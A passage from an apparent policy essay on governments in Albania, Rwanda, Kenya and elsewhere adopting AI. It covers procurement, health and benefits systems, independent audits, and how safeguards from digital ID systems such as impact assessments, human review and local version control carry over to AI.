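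On 17 November 2026 the public broadcaster's website announced that "Minister Diella" was presenting a new model of centralised procurement (Kalemi 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, published by the government's Media and Information Agency, reported Rama as saying that the government was now ready to start building the AI system and that Diella was still being prepared. The system, which was meant to deliver incorruptible tenders, was still unbuilt fourteen months after they were promised. The agency added that people would continue to make the decisions.

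Rama's evidence of progress therefore comes from other reforms. He said that 23.5% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bidder, compared with 32.3% in the European Union, and that tenders negotiated without prior notice had fallen from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4%. These may be real improvements, but counting bidders does not show whether they agreed in advance who would win.

Prosecutors have accused senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that the agency's director and deputy director faced charges, that nobody had yet been indicted, and that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The case still matters for Diella because if an official writes a specification that only one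 company can meet, even an impartial evaluator will choose that company.

Albania changed its procurement law in 2024 to allow AI at several stages, but Brojka (2026) found in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* that the changes did not make clear who was accountable. At a June roundtable described in the European Movement in Albania's *Working Group for Chapter 5* (2026), Brojka added that public bodies had little capacity to audit algorithms and that records of past tenders were incomplete. A model trained on those records could keep favouring the companies that won before.

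These risks come mostly from domestic politics. Microsoft and OpenAI supplied the technology, but Albanians wrote the specifications and the law and ran the agency under investigation.

The actor Anila Bisha is suing for €1 million over the use of her face and voice for Diella. According to her court filing, the contract she signed in December 2024 let the government use them for the portal's chatbot for one year. She says nobody told her about the ministerial role. The government says her claim has no basis. Her complaint resembles the worry about reusing voters' fingerprints in a national register, since in both cases the state uses something for a purpose other than the one people gave it for.

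### Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic

In February 2026 Rwanda and Anthropic signed a three-year memorandum of understanding covering health, education and government software. Anthropic will support the health ministry's plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and deaths in childbirth. It will also give government developers access to its Claude models, training and usage credits. The memorandum formalises an earlier education deal that included 2,000 paid Claude licences for teachers and a learning assistant in eight African countries.

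Both sides say that Rwanda is in charge. Anthropic mentions "local autonomy over how new technologies are introduced", and the announcement by Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, stresses "strong country ownership". Neither gives any measurements or explains who will hold patients' data, what happens when the credits run out, or how Rwanda could move to another supplier. A memorandum of this kind is usually a statement of intent, so these terms may appear in later contracts.

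Rwanda's dependence will vary with how its developers use the models. If they use Claude to write ordinary software, such as a program for booking clinic appointments, the country will own software that keeps working after the agreement ends, provided its own engineers understand the code well enough to maintain it. If they build services that send each patient's question to Claude, those services will stop when the credits run out, unless the government pays or switches to another model.

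### An AI adviser in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has produced much better evidence. In 2025 Penda and OpenAI published a study of AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It reviews a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a possible serious mistake. The clinician decides what to do. Penda adapted the tool to Kenyan practice through the instructions given to the model, without retraining it.

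The study compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The share of patients who said they felt better afterwards did not differ significantly between the groups. This is good evidence that the tool improved the care that clinicians recorded, but it doesn't show that patients became healthier. OpenAI also helped conduct this study of its own product.

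Penda's result is of little use for judging software that decides claims. When AI Consult raises a false alarm, a clinician spends a minute checking it and the patient still gets treated, but the same kind of mistake in a benefits system may leave a family without aid.

### Fewer than twenty audits

Independent evidence about AI in poorer countries is scarce. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years. They found no fully published audit of this kind in Sub-Saharan Africa. By comparison, Latin American governments alone have at least 234 known algorithms in use or development. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write for the foundation of Eticas, an auditing organisation that carried out several of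 the audits they discuss, so they have an interest in persuading funders to pay for more. Their count also depends on the definition of an audit, though the total would be small even if they missed half.

One of their own audits shows what an outsider can find in a system that scores children's risk of harm. The system is used in a southern Latin American country that they do not name. It covers 3.9 million children and sends local offices a monthly list of those in the top 5% of risk. An international institution funded the system and prompted the audit.

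The developers had tried five measures of harm and chosen the one their model could predict best, which was whether the authorities would separate a child from the family. Separation is a poor substitute for harm because many mistreated children never come to the authorities' attention. The developers reported a score of 0.94, meaning that the model ranks a child who was separated as riskier than one who was not 94% of the time. But only about 3 children in 1,000 are separated, and at the threshold that triggers alerts the model caught 73% of the separated children.

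If those rates held for all 3.9 million children, about 11,700 would be separated. The model would flag about 8,500 of them and miss 3,200. It would flag 195,000 children in total, so only about one alert in 23 would concern a child whom the authorities later separated. A caseworker who hears "94%" would probably expect far more of the alerts to be correct.

The choice of measure meets the earlier test for an encoded value, since the developers had alternatives and their choice disadvantaged children whom the state had overlooked. The auditors also noted that migrant children were probably missing from the data because many had no national identification number. Gaps in an identity system can thus carry over into an AI system built on it. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it.

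Eticas also audited Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be deteriorating. The auditors found that it underestimated risk most often for younger women and recommended warning staff about this. The Inter-American Development Bank published the results, so hospitals could read the finding and act on it.

Government secrecy makes such work harder, because people cannot ask for an audit of a system they don't know exists. In the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), which covers 135 countries, fewer than one government in five discloses its own use of AI, and only 28 countries have independent oversight bodies. The data end in September 2025, so they exclude the newest laws.

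### What AI changes about the comparison

Imported AI resembles an imported identity system in that developers abroad choose most of the defaults, the buyer depends on a supplier, and few outsiders check the results. A weak fallback would also hurt the same people, because claimants without papers are unusual cases for both a model and an enrolment clerk.

AI models are much easier to instruct than identity systems. Changing a rule in an identity system may require paying the vendor, but an official can type a new rule for a language model in Swahili or Albanian and see the effect the same afternoon. This increases local control and weakens any claim that the importer is stuck with foreign defaults.

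Instructions to a model are less reliable than code. If a model follows a rule 99.5% of the time, an office that handles 100,000 claims a month will make 500 decisions that break the rule. It is safer to let the model read letters and documents and have ordinary software apply the benefit rules, which an auditor can then read line by line.

The part that remains in the model is hard to inspect. Testing helps, but ruling out rare mistakes takes many cases. If a ministry tests 3,000 valid claims and the model wrongly refuses none, the ministry can be 95% confident only that the true rate of wrongful refusals is below about 0.1%. At 100,000 valid claims a month, that could still mean up to 100 wrongful refusals. The test claims must also resemble the real ones, because tidy forms from the capital would be poor evidence of how the model handles a herder's handwritten letter.

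The developer can also change the model while based in another country. Vodafone had similar remote control over M-Pesa, which it ran from servers in Britain. A contract can fix the fingerprint threshold in an ID system because it is a single number. But a new version of a language model may change thousands of behaviours at once, including some that nobody at the ministry had thought to test, and the old test results no longer apply.

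Finally, many offices can end up with the same model. Suppose three offices each wrongly refuse 5% of applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse about 125 people in every million. If they share a model that makes mistakes on the same feature, such as a missing surname, they could all refuse as many as 50,000. As with worn fingerprints, the same people would fail everywhere. Different instructions and records would make the offices' mistakes less alike, so the real figure would fall in between. Aadhaar already creates this risk within India, where hundreds of schemes rely on one database, while a popular AI model can spread the same weakness across several countries. Sharing a model also means that one careful audit can help every office that uses it.

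Campaigners may also find AI harder to challenge because it seldom arrives all at once. Huduma Namba had a launch date, so lawyers had a specific event to try to stop. Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme writes in a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues that governments rarely adopt AI through a single national decision. It accumulates through purchases, software and everyday routines. A ministry could get an AI assistant in an office software update without anyone thinking to hold a public debate.

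### Which safeguards carry over

Kenya's duty to carry out an impact assessment applies to AI almost unchanged. It depends on the risk to people's rights, so it covers software that reads letters as well as software that compares fingerprints. A useful assessment of an AI system would include the refusal rate for each group of claimants, measured with the instructions that staff will use. Officials would have to repeat the measurement whenever the supplier changed the model.

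Between 2022 and 2026 Eticas carried out thirteen light assessments with the German development agency GIZ in Africa and Asia. For a Ugandan system that estimates coffee yields from photographs, the assessors advised including more women in the data and removing farmers' identities before any public release. Both changes cost little before launch. But Galdon Clavell and Magaard found that teams that followed the advice received no certificate and no advantage in bidding for contracts. Albania has not yet built its procurement system, so it could still make an assessment a condition of the contract.

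Fallback rules for ID systems are harder to apply to language models because a model's mistakes are harder to notice. When a fingerprint reader rejects a customer, she and the shopkeeper both know that the check has failed. A wrong answer from a language model can look exactly like a right one, so a rule for what to do "if the system fails" may never take effect. An office could let the model approve claims but send every proposed refusal to a person. That would protect claimants but would not catch false approvals, so staff would also need to check a random sample of approvals.

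The number of officers needed for human review depends on how many claims the model proposes to refuse. If it proposes to refuse 8% of 100,000 claims a month and an officer can review 40 a day for 20 days, the ministry needs ten officers. A ministry that buys AI in order to dismiss its claims staff will not have them, and its promise of human review would then fail much as Jharkhand's code-by-phone rule did. Rama has promised that anyone with an objection to a tender can have the whole process reviewed by hand. The promise is welcome, but the review is only as honest as the officials who carry it out, and distrust of officials was the reason for Diella.

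Election observers in Ghana improved how the machines ran partly by being present. Observers learn very little from watching an AI system, because its decisions leave no visible trace, so they need access to its records and permission to run test cases. Two disputes show how much this access depends on the authorities. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana that matches people's records across databases, but could not get access to it. In Buenos Aires, a court ordered technical examinations of a facial recognition system meant to find fugitives. The examiners found that it had been used to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the courts declared the system unconstitutional.

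Courts move slowly, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. This could work where a funder already reviews the plans, as the World Bank did with Albania's specifications. The funder would also have to require publication, since the report on the child-risk system was not released. These conditions would reduce self-rule by giving foreign funders another say over a government's systems. A government could limit that loss by choosing the auditors jointly with the funder and writing the right of access into its own law.

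The right to contest a decision carries over from ID systems to AI as a legal principle, but to use it a claimant has to know that software was involved and why her claim was refused. The reason given should name the rule and the document that decided the case. Asking the model to explain the decision afterwards is a poor substitute, since it can produce a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the result.

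Contesting a decision also has to be safe. Albanian prosecutors suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Software that ranks bids fairly would not have protected him. Most benefit claimants face no such danger, but they have no lawyer and much less money than a bidder, so they need to be able to appeal for free and in person.

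Local control of changes carries over only partly from ID systems to AI. A ministry can rewrite the instructions it gives a model, but to control the model itself it would need to run a downloadable one on its own computers. Nobody abroad could then alter that model or switch it off, but the ministry would have to pay for the hardware and engineers and might have to settle for a less capable model.

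Open models could in principle do for AI what MOSIP does for identity systems. The Digital Public Goods Alliance certifies open software and data that meet its standards for public benefit. But in his foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes that no AI system had yet qualified as a digital public good. He adds that a model can carry an open licence and still be out of reach because the data, computers and expertise needed to run it are elsewhere. Officials from the Asian Development Bank, which paid for the study, warn in their own foreword that releasing every component could make misuse easier.

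Stinckwich and colleagues recommend that countries invest in their own ability to evaluate and audit such systems before adopting them. That order makes sense even for a ministry that rents a closed model, since it cannot object to a change it cannot detect. The ministry could start by keeping a few thousand past claims, with the correct decisions agreed by experienced officers, and running every new version on them. The contract would then have to let the ministry stay on the old version for some months if the new one did worse.
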